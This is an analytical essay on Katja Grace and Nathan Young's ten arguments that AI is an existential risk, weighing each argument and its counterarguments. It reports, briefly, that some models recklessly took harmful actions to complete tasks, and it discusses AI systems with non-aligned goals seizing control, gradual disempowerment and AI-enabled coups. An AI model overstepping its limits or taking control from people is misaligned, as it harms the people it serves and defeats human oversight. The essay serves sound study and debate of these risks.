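# Katja Grace and Nathan Young's ten arguments that AI is an existential risk

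## What the list is and how it was made

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a list that Katja Grace and Nathan Young published on 13 August 2024 on the blog of AI Impacts, a nonprofit research organisation. They cross-posted it to LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where the dangers of AI are often debated. Each entry presents one argument in a few numbered premises, followed by short counterarguments, and readers could vote on how compelling they found the argument. The post is a snapshot of a page on the AI Impacts Wiki, which also has longer pages on most of the arguments.

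An existential risk here is a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the long-run future. This follows the wording of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page behind the post. Philosophers tend to use a slightly different definition. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), follows the philosopher Toby Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The two definitions may disagree about a future that AI systems run well. The first counts it as a catastrophe because humans would have lost their influence, but the second may not, because humanity's potential might survive. Two of the ten arguments address this gap with a separate premise that a future without human control would probably be bad.

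According to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry, Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend. AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Grace is its lead researcher and has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. Its most discussed work is a survey of AI researchers. Grace wrote for AI Impacts in October 2025 that the survey had run four times since 2016, with 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round.

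Young is a forecaster and software developer. In April 2024, the podcast episode *Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* introduced him as a "tentative AI optimist" and gave his p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, as 2–9%. So at least one of the two thought the catastrophe unlikely while helping to set out the arguments that AI could cause it. The wiki also credits a third author, Josh Hart, who is not named on the blog post.

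The ten arguments, in the order of the post, are these:

1. **Competent non-aligned agents.** People will build capable AI systems that pursue goals on their own, will fail to give them acceptable goals, and will lose the future to them.
2. **Second species.** Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so an AI "species" with better ones would dominate humans.
3. **Loss of control via inferiority.** AI systems will make better decisions than people, so people will hand over most decisions and lose control of the future.
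4. **Loss of control via speed.** AI will make events move too fast for human choices to count.
5. **Human non-alignment.** People whom AI empowers may choose futures that most other people would consider catastrophic.
6. **Catastrophic tools.** AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands.
7. **Powerful black boxes.** Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, and powerful systems of that kind could go wrong on a catastrophic scale.
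8. **Multi-agent dynamics.** AI will intensify competition, which can produce outcomes that nobody wants.
9. **Large impacts.** AI will change the world a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks.
10. **Expert opinion.** The median members of relevant expert groups often put something like 0.4% to 5% on extinction or similar disempowerment from AI.

### How one case became many

The AI researcher Richard Ngo used to take the various reasons for working on AI safety as facets of a single idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he described changing his mind at a conference that year, where he noticed how much the attendees' reasons varied. He separated six arguments. By calling them distinct he meant that a person can believe any one without believing the others, though he admitted that his categories were subjective and overlapped significantly.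 They run roughly from the specific to the general:

- A superintelligent maximiser of almost any goal would seize control.
- Nobody knows how to make an AI system actually try to do what its designers want.
- Economic competition would hand the world to AI systems that do not prioritise human values.
- No human is safe with absolute power.
- People could misuse AI, or make disastrous mistakes with it.
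- Anything likely to have effects as large as AI's deserves investigation.

Most of these recognisably survive among the ten. Competent non-aligned agents recombines the first two, and catastrophic tools covers much of the fifth. The sixth is still called large impacts, a title that AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) credits to Ngo ("x-risk" means existential risk). His argument had a weak version, that AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and a strong version, that humans will become the second most intelligent species on the planet and can expect to lose control of their future. AI Impacts split off the strong version as the second species argument.

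Ngo was asking whether AI safety deserves people's work, and the 2021 page still concluded that advanced AI is especially worth trying to influence. By 2024, the same consideration had become a reason to expect catastrophe. That conclusion is harder to support, because something can be worth influencing without being especially dangerous.

Ngo was also uneasy about having found so many arguments. He wrote that weak arguments are easy to make up, that a single strong one outweighs them all, and that it is a warning sign of motivated thinking when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change. But he also offered a counterargument, an analogy he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a worried person might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction larger than expected, or political instability. These fears are quite different,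 but the overall concern was sound. The analogy seems fair, but it shows only that a danger can be real when people give many different reasons for it. It doesn't help distinguish the nuclear case from one where people kept finding new reasons for something they already believed.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out that case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe; and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. Most of the post discusses where this case might fail. Economic pressure may favour systems that reliably tidy a house or run a social media account without any drive to control everything. An AI system's values might differ from a given person's no more than other people's values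 do. For gaps like these, Grace described what the world might look like if the gap mattered, for instance an economy full of AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable or direct traffic well, and rarely do anything shocking. She told readers she was seeking their feedback on the arguments before making AI Impacts pages about arguments for AI risk and the replies to them.

The resulting wiki page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, keeps the three steps and explicitly assumes that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action to reduce the risk. It says the argument appears "suggestive but not watertight". The word "malign" in the title later became "non-aligned", which fits better because the argument requires goals that conflict with human welfare, not ill will.

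By July 2024 the wiki also had an overview, AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, which grouped arguments by the disaster each one describes. It judged that the evidence appeared to suggest a substantial existential risk, though none of the known arguments was conclusive. A companion page, AI Impacts' *Scenario: malign AI agents control the future*, graded individual arguments. It rated the case from agents with bad goals as the most suggestive. It said that the second species argument and the argument that humans will "lose control" do not appear valid as stated, and that the argument from speed is only "heuristically suggestive". The August post includes none of these grades, because Grace and Young left readers to judge the arguments themselves.

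### From eleven arguments to ten

A June 2024 draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has eleven entries and a note that it leaves out evidence from opinion. Grace and Young later merged three entries into one, catastrophic tools, and added expert opinion, which brought the published list to ten. The table compares the two versions of the list with the scenarios in the overview.

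| Scenario in the wiki overview | June draft | Published list |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents control the future | Competent malign agents; second species; inferiority; speed | Competent non-aligned agents; second species; inferiority; speed |
| AI empowers bad human actors | Vulnerable world; lone actors; normal people's utopias | Catastrophic tools; human non-alignment |
| Misdirected AI work causes destruction nobody wanted | Catastrophic accidents | Catastrophic tools |
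| AI accelerates destructive competition | Multi-agent dynamics | Multi-agent dynamics |
| General evidence, with no particular scenario | Large impacts | Large impacts; expert opinion |
| No place in the overview | Powerful systems we don't understand | Powerful black boxes |

The three merged entries had described different mechanisms. In the vulnerable world argument, some technology gives small groups extreme destructive power without giving everyone else a defence, and AI either is that technology or produces it. The lone actors argument is about labour. Large projects have always needed many people, which makes it harder to carry out a project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as ending humanity. AI that does the work removes that obstacle. The accidents argument requires only that more powerful technologies are available, not that anyone intends harm.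 The published argument that replaced these, catastrophic tools, has premises about how fast dangerous technologies will arrive and how many people will have access to them. The premise about access keeps much of the vulnerable world argument, and the accidents argument may fit under it too. The published version omits the point about labour, which was arguably the most specific to AI of the three.

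Meanwhile, the four arguments that the overview had grouped under a single scenario each kept their own entry. The published list therefore divides the arguments about AI systems taking control more finely than those about people destroying things with AI's help. Readers who judge by the number of entries will get a lopsided impression of where the case is strong, and the June draft could have given them a different one.

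Some arguments were on the list before proponents had been found for them. In *Request for AI risk quotes*, a public question that uses several of the June draft's titles, Young wrote that he, Grace and Hart were collecting quotations for each argument and were struggling to find proponents for five of them: speed, inferiority, multi-agent dynamics, large impacts and black boxes. For the argument from malign agents, he also wanted a short quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. He was confident that Yudkowsky believed the argument but could not find him stating it in under 250 words.

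The search had mixed results. The published post lists three names for inferiority, one each for speed, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts, and none for black boxes. Ngo is listed for large impacts because of his 2019 post, which he introduced by saying that he did not necessarily endorse the arguments in it. An argument can be good without a proponent, but these entries look more like considerations that Grace and her colleagues thought worth writing down than positions that people in the field had defended.

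### What an entry contains

A typical entry opens with a picture and a caption that offers an analogy. The picture for loss of control via inferiority shows the coronation of Henry VI, a child king who had official power but far less competence than his advisers. A typical entry then gives two to four numbered premises and one to three "selected counterarguments". It ends with the people who have "favorably discussed" the argument, the year of the relevant text, and a link to a longer wiki page.

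The post sometimes leaves out many counterarguments. It gives three against the argument about competent non-aligned agents, while AI Impacts' longer page, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, gives seven. One it omits is that whether the argument works depends on quantities, such as how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from human ones, and how much more capable it is than everyone else.

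The summaries also differ in how complete their arguments are. Only the catastrophic tools summary ends with the words "poses an existential risk". The second species summary ends with AI dominating humans, which might or might not be a catastrophe, and the multi-agent dynamics summary ends with the premise that AI will intensify competition, without a conclusion. In some entries the bad outcome will happen, and in others it probably will or may, so readers who vote on them are comparing claims of different strength.

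In one of two footnotes qualifying the list, Young estimated an 80% chance that each person named with an argument endorsed it at the time of the quotation, and added that they might think another argument stronger or more complete. The post makes twenty such attributions, to thirteen people (including Grace), so by his estimate about four are probably wrong. The wiki lists the same names under a stronger heading, as people who "probably endorse" the argument.

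### Why it matters whether the arguments are independent

In the other footnote, Grace and Young warn that their arguments are meant as different lines of reasoning but often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some use different concepts to describe the same causal path to the same catastrophe.

Suppose a person starts out giving 1% to an existential catastrophe from AI. In odds, that is 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, takes a simple form here:

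new odds = old odds × strength of the first argument × strength of the second, given the first

The strength of an argument is the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Suppose two arguments would each triple the odds if taken alone. If they are independent, the odds go from 1:99 to 3:99 and then to 9:99, a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. If the second only restates the evidence behind the first, its strength *given the first* is 1, so the odds stay at 3:99, a probability of about 2.9%. If the evidence partly overlaps, the probability is somewhere in between.

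The difference becomes very large with more arguments. Ten independent arguments that each tripled the odds would multiply them by 59,049 and raise the same person's estimate from 1% to about 99.8%, whereas ten restatements of one argument would raise it only to 2.9%.

Scenarios raise a similar problem. If two independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, but if they are the same route described twice, it is 5%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gave this sort of dependence as a reason not to ask voters how much each argument should multiply their odds.

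Nobody has measured how much the arguments overlap, but some of the overlap is visible in their premises. Expert opinion clearly overlaps with the other nine, since experts presumably hold their views partly because of arguments like those. Competent non-aligned agents and second species both depend on the claim that greater ability brings control. Someone who comes to doubt that claim has to find both arguments weaker, and probably loss of control via inferiority as well. Catastrophic tools would be mostly unaffected, because people can misuse a dangerous technology whatever AI systems can do on their own.

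## Four arguments that humans will lose control to AI systems

In four of the ten arguments, AI systems rather than people end up deciding how the future goes. The "competent non-aligned agents" argument is the most developed of the four, and the others often depend on its premises.

### Competent non-aligned agents

AI Impacts' longer version of this argument assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that people will take no further special action against the danger. "Superhuman" here means at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and substantially better at some. AI Impacts assumes inaction because it wants to inform decisions about whether to act, not because it thinks inaction is likely. So a reader could accept the argument and still expect a good outcome if they expect people to respond in time.

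The longer version fills in the three steps from Grace's 2022 post:

1. Some superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Such systems are commercially valuable, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it.
2. The outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Nobody has a description of any human's goals, or a reliable procedure for giving an AI system a particular goal. Goals that are useful for a while but dangerous in the long run, such as raising one company's revenue, are easy to find.
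3. These systems will get their way, either quickly, by means of powerful new technologies, or gradually, as they accumulate resources and power.

The step from having goals to having catastrophic goals looks weakest. AI Impacts defines goal-directedness loosely enough to include humans, whose preferences are often inconsistent. But a small error in a system's goals is catastrophic mainly if the system pursues them relentlessly and gathers whatever power would help. AI Impacts itself offers horses as a counterexample. They have goals of a sort, and are plausibly worth much more than they would be if they zealously optimised for something. If the AI systems that people want to buy are like horses in this respect, they can be goal-directed without being dangerous. However, horses need riders, and much of the appeal of AI agents is that they can work without someone directing them. AI Impacts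 also mentions "coherence arguments", which hold roughly that inconsistent preferences put whoever has them at a disadvantage. These arguments may imply that weakly goal-directed systems become more strongly goal-directed over time, but it is unclear how well they support that conclusion.

Another objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that the argument was more compelling when understanding natural language seemed hard for computers. Language models learn from human writing and now have a sophisticated grasp of human motives. This answers part of the case, because developers don't need to write out a description of human goals if the system already has a good one. But a system can understand a motive without having it. A con artist, for example, can be more dangerous because he understands his victim's hopes. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Yudkowsky says the danger comes from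 AI that predicts the world correctly and steers it successfully, not from AI that tries to help and makes a mistake.

It is therefore unclear whether training gives AI systems acceptable motives or only an understanding of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that some of its models had recklessly taken harmful actions to complete their assigned tasks, but it found no goals beyond those tasks. This finding gives some support to the worry about useful but dangerous goals, since a system that single-mindedly raises a company's revenue is also following instructions, but it is weak evidence that AI systems will want outcomes as bad as extinction.

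A system with terrible goals still has to be able to achieve them. AI Impacts uses forks to show why greater intelligence might not be enough. Most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on the end of a handle, so even a brilliant machine could not make forks that are twice as good. Mathematics seems to have more room for improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Nobody knows whether persuasion, politics and military strategy are more like mathematics or forks. An AI system would also be competing with people who have AI tools of their own and who begin with most of the world's money, territory and weapons.

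Corporations can also do far more than any individual and have goals that differ from human welfare, so if the argument works for AI, it seems to show that corporations are an existential risk too. One LessWrong commenter accepted this for some corporations, if nobody kept them in check, but could not describe exactly how a corporation would end humanity. The commenter cited Exxon's suppression of its own climate research and the companies that ignored the dangers of leaded petrol. Another reader asked why the checks that work on corporations would not work on AI. The answer was that multinationals already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in tax law, and an organisation with general AI could look for gaps in any rule at much greater scale.

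That reply explains why AI could make organisations harder to govern, but it ignores that governments would have AI too. A more important difference may be that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, resign or tell the press, and they need a liveable world like everyone else. An organisation run by AI systems could lack these restraints.

### Second species

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Russell calls the question behind the argument "the gorilla problem": can humans keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines? Bostrom asks why chimpanzees have not flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do so better.

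It also quotes Carlsmith, whose essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AI systems would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. He adds that the comparison with an alien arrival is incomplete because people get to build the AI systems.

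Unlike chimpanzees, who had no say in what humans would want, developers have at least some influence over what AI systems want. To conclude that AI will dominate humans, one must therefore also assume that its goals will conflict with theirs and that developers will fail to prevent this, which is the claim about goals from the argument about non-aligned agents. In another passage on the page, Ngo makes the condition explicit, saying that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" *if* AI systems don't want to obey. With this condition included, the second species argument is mostly a more vivid version of the argument about non-aligned agents, so someone who has already weighed that argument has little reason to become more worried on hearing this one.

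The claim about animals is also doubtful. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it is not clear that they dominate beetles in any sense. A defender could say that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, perhaps the ability to make complex tools and plan years ahead. This may be right, but humans are the only species known to have crossed such a threshold, and one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

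Humans might dominate because they can communicate and store knowledge in culture and artifacts, rather than because of their individual intelligence. Grace and Young partly meet this objection by writing of superior "cognitive and coordination abilities", where the wiki page mentions only cognitive ones. The objection may also strengthen the argument. Developers train language models on a huge stock of human writing and can run many copies of a trained model, so if accumulated culture is what made humans powerful, AI systems start with a large share of it.

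Grace and Young's remaining counterargument is that powerful countries did not wipe out the countries they colonised, most of which eventually became independent. This is a better reason to doubt that AI will cause human extinction than to doubt that humans will lose influence for a long time. Colonial powers also needed the labour and cooperation of the people they ruled, which gave those people some leverage, but advanced AI systems may not need anything from humans. Progress since 2024 has made it more plausible that AI will surpass human abilities, but it is little evidence that superior ability leads to dominance.

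### Loss of control via inferiority

In this argument, people may give up control voluntarily, by leaving most decisions to AI systems that decide better than they do. Grace and Young compare humanity to a child king. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. He has to hire someone to run it, and many adults apply. Interviews, work trials and references can show him who seems capable, but not so easily who will act in his interests. He might do quite well with trustworthy advisers, so his problem is telling which advisers he can trust.

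The published list omits the wiki page's premise that AI systems will often be able to make decisions nobody intentionally gave them, because they will be good enough at decision-making to manipulate situations. Without this premise, the argument is only about delegation, and people can delegate a decision without losing control over its results. The premise adds the claim that AI systems will take control from people, but the argument then needs some reason to think they would want to, which again depends on their goals.

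The main objection relies on that distinction. People already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes, and it does not generally disempower them. A delivery company whose software plans every route still decides where the parcels go. Grace and Young add that individuals avoid being overpowered by companies, even though companies are more competent, and that people could similarly track which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. But competition helps only if users can judge the results, and the heir in Cotra's analogy has plenty of applicants but can't tell which ones to trust.

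### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, supply much of the explanation that the short list leaves out. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought, so they eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending for around 70%. If AI replaces workers, people lose their main source of income and so have less influence as consumers, and a strike no longer threatens anyone. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

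This could happen even if no AI system seeks power, because firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which companies replace managers with AI to avoid falling behind, then need more AI to keep up with the faster pace. By the end of this process, nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. People might try to protect their position through politics, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the state and the culture too.

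They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may remain rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such a loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic means of ever restoring their influence. Permanence is much harder to establish than the loss itself.

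In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned a great deal, governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects this process to concentrate power in a small group of people unless the AI is non-aligned. He guesses that well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely to disempower all humans as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from non-aligned AI is to occur. He also points out that a gradual process gives people time to understand what is happening and respond.

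Kulveit replied that formal ownership might not bring real control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of the king, who once had a lot of say over it and now has almost none. In his view, the few dozen people at the top of governments and large companies do not really control them, and the AI systems of these institutions would serve the institution more than its nominal leaders. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power smoothly, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the example is closer to a violent takeover than to a quiet loss of control, but it still supports Kulveit's more limited point that someone can formally hold power long after losing it in practice.

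Davidson also tried to build the best version of the theory. In it, AI systems do not seek power, but they give people only a small part of the value they produce and spend the rest on activities worthless to humans. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind, and people adopt ideologies that justify the arrangement. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The scenario requires AI bad enough to waste the future but not bad enough to sabotage research that would fix it, and he doubts that this balance would last.

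Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that holds it back. People organise against changes they dislike, and conflict can reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why coordinated resistance would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail. Their conclusion that the loss of control would be effectively irreversible depends on resistance failing.

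There is little evidence yet of the economic change that would start the process. Carollo and other economists at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effects on the US labour market are small and mixed so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests that people may first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, some of the drift could begin before AI replaces many workers.

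The argument from inferiority also has to show that a future without human control would be bad. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Such a future may count as an existential catastrophe under some definitions but not others, and a reader who cares more about how well the future goes than about who runs it might not worry about it.

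### Loss of control via speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* argues that fast events could leave people without meaningful control, because people need time to notice problems, understand them and prepare a response. It illustrates this with a driver who sees an obstacle but travels some distance before touching the brakes, so even perfect brakes may not prevent a crash.

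AI Impacts distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, which is also a version of the argument from inferiority. New AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did in the past. AI may speed up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons, and all of this may make society change faster. One kind of speed can occur without the others. For example, a chatbot could be fast while society changes slowly, and that would not be much of a threat to human control.

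How much speed matters depends on how long a response takes. For something that doubles at a steady rate:

growth during the response = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government needs 12 months to respond to a new danger. If the danger doubles every year, it will be twice as large by the time the government acts. If it doubles every four months, it will be eight times as large. But if AI also cuts the response time to four months, the danger will only double in that time. How much the danger grows depends on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time, so faster change reduces control only if responses don't speed up as much.

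Grace and Young also say that the pace at which humans can participate is not fixed. AI could help people detect dangers, analyse them and draft rules. It is less obvious that AI could shorten elections, court cases or negotiations between rival states, and a response can be no faster than its slowest necessary step. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that can't be addressed without those processes.

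AI Impacts also questions whether deliberate steering has contributed much to civilisation's survival so far. If it has not, losing the ability to steer might matter less than the argument requires. This is only partly reassuring, since people may have needed little steering when fewer technologies could destroy them. Another objection is that the argument seems to apply to many technologies, most of which turned out not to threaten humanity.

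AI Impacts supports the argument with only one quotation, a passage by Carlsmith about "warning shots", accidents or near misses that reveal a danger. If highly capable AI agents arrive soon after the first serious warning shots, people will have less time to learn from them. But in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on extremely rapid escalation in AI capabilities. He treats speed as worsening the danger from power-seeking AI, which is a more modest claim than that speed alone could end human control.

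AI is improving quickly in 2026. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, and say progress is accelerating by some measures. At the estimated rate, models would become nine times more efficient during a response that took two years.

The wider economy has changed much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small partly because the United States imports most of the equipment. His estimate covers the extra demand from spending but not productivity gains, though he describes the signs of those as "debatable and not large".

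The premise that AI will produce very rapid changes looks right for AI technology but, so far, wrong for the economy as a whole. This gap gives institutions some time to adapt, but GDP is a poor measure of whether they are adapting fast enough. A new system could make it much easier to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon long before it visibly affected economic output. The economic effects may also come later. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, and that most of the labour market transition is still to come.

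## Six arguments from human values, dangerous technology, opacity, competition, scale and expert opinion

The remaining six arguments could hold even if AI systems never had goals of their own. People could cause a catastrophe using AI, or competition could lead them into one. The arguments from large impacts and expert opinion aren't about any particular catastrophe.

### Human non-alignment

People with very different moral views often agree about what to do now. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. If they had far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. AI may give some people that much power, and most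 other people may find the results catastrophic.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, explains the pattern by saying that people fit moral systems to the same familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor. The systems therefore agree about those cases and diverge about strange ones.

Different goals don't always conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Turning everything into red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it. The example depends on both of them wanting to change everything, which few people do. One commenter on LessWrong thought many people could be satisfied with a small region of the universe, but worried that those who want to control everything are also the most likely to end up controlling powerful AI. Another suggested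 that everyone who wants only a share could unite against anyone who tries to take the whole. Similar coalitions may have helped prevent world conquest since 1945, but if someone suddenly gained a lead in AI, a coalition might not have enough time to form or enough power to resist.

All humans might largely agree on which outcomes are good if they reflected for long enough. But this would help little unless powerful people reflected before acting, and nothing forces them to do so.

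Grace and Young also object that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. Literacy, for example, empowers people with incompatible values too. A defender has to answer that AI may empower a few people at everyone else's expense. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The three researchers worry about AI workforces that obey a leader rather than the law, secret loyalties built into systems others rely on, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems.

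*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who raised concerns about the concentration of power more often than almost anything else. Interviews can't establish how likely a coup is, and a coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers, or successors like them, kept power more or less forever. Still, the argument is much better with a premise about concentrated power, which the published version lacks.

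### Catastrophic tools

Some technologies other than AI would probably endanger humanity if anyone developed them. According to this argument, AI will bring them sooner and put them in more hands. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* separates four versions:

- AI speeds up the discovery of dangerous technologies, such as engineered plagues.
- AI gives small groups destructive power against which nobody else has a defence.
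- AI does the work on destructive projects that most people would refuse to join.
- AI fills the world with powerful technologies, which makes a catastrophic accident more likely.

The last three are the draft entries that Grace and Young merged. The first also requires assuming that a danger is worse if it comes sooner.

AI Impacts objects that AI should also speed up the work of reducing these dangers. Whether this is enough depends on how much of that work AI can speed up. Suppose that without AI a weapon would arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 24, leaving people exposed for 4 years. If AI halves both times, the weapon arrives in 10 years and the defence in 12, so people are exposed for only 2 years. But suppose that 12 of the defence's 24 years go on safety trials, manufacturing and distribution, which AI can't shorten. The defence then takes 6 + 12 = 18 years, and people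 are exposed for 8. AI can therefore lengthen the exposure even if it speeds up research on weapons and defences equally.

Grace and Young themselves object that a technology can exist without anyone using it, and that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. Countries have built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and used only two in war, which supports the first point. But only a handful of governments have had to show that restraint, so their record is less reassuring if AI gives many more people the choice.

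The evidence about access is less reassuring than it was in 2024, when the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote that there was no strong evidence of AI systems helping people to make biological weapons. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, says that some developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The evidence is more direct in computer security. The researcher Dawn Song, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, wrote that AI agents can now discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. This supports the premises about speed and access. The step from more dangerous tools to extinction still has the least support, and even a very destructive cyberattack would normally fall far short of ending humanity.

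### Powerful black boxes

Engineers have mostly built technology by understanding how its parts work. AI developers instead start with a random system and repeatedly adjust it towards the behaviour they want, so they don't know what mechanisms it ends up with. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to do something unwanted, and if they are powerful, the results may be catastrophic.

In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) name no proponent, and they doubt the historical claim that people have developed technology largely by understanding how it works. Drug development, for example, seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. So opaque technology is not new, but that doesn't show that opaque AI is safe. A drug that passes its trials will mostly affect later patients as it affected earlier ones, whereas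 people use AI systems for tasks that no test covered.

A more serious problem is that opaque systems could fail more often without any failure being large enough to threaten humanity. The argument relies on other arguments on the list to explain how a failure could be that large. It fits best with the argument from competent non-aligned agents, because opacity helps explain how developers could give a system terrible goals without noticing.

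AI systems are also less opaque than they were. A single neuron, a small unit of a network, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these systems, can separate those concepts with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activity as a larger set of patterns with only a few active at once. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract millions of these patterns, called features, from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many matched recognisable concepts, and strengthening or weakening a feature could change the model's behaviour. These findings make it harder to claim that nobody can understand the mechanisms. But someone who knows what many of the features represent may still be unable to predict what they will do together in a new situation, which is what people would need to know to prevent accidents.

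A LessWrong commenter went further and called "black box" a mischaracterisation. The commenter argued that current AI can't hide anything in its own weights because it has no access to them, and that any AI that improves itself will need modular parts with comprehensible roles. The features that Anthropic found give some support to the claim about modular parts. The claim about hiding matters less, because a system can surprise its developers without hiding anything from them.

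### Multi-agent dynamics

The argument from competition starts from the premise that competition can produce results that none of the competitors want. This can happen because the behaviour that survives best spreads, whether or not anyone likes it, or because the stakes are so high that well-meaning rivals' best moves endanger everyone, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. The second premise is that AI will intensify such competition.

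The published argument stops there. To establish an existential risk, it would also have to show that at least one of these competitions could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, and that people would fail to restrain it. In *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, AI Impacts says it knows of no case with so bad an outcome. The examples there are much less severe. If AI makes it easy to compare prices, companies that treat workers well may lose to slightly cheaper ones. If AI helps companies find pesticides whose harms are hard to trace, those that refuse to use them may go out of business.

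AI could also make competition less destructive. One LessWrong commenter argued that information technology makes it much easier for people to coordinate. An AI system that reliably recognises trucks in satellite images can help detect breaches of nuclear treaties. An AI inspector could work inside a weapons laboratory if its design were open and every side could verify that it would report violations and nothing else. Countries could then accept inspections without exposing their military secrets. The commenter thought this might be about a year away.

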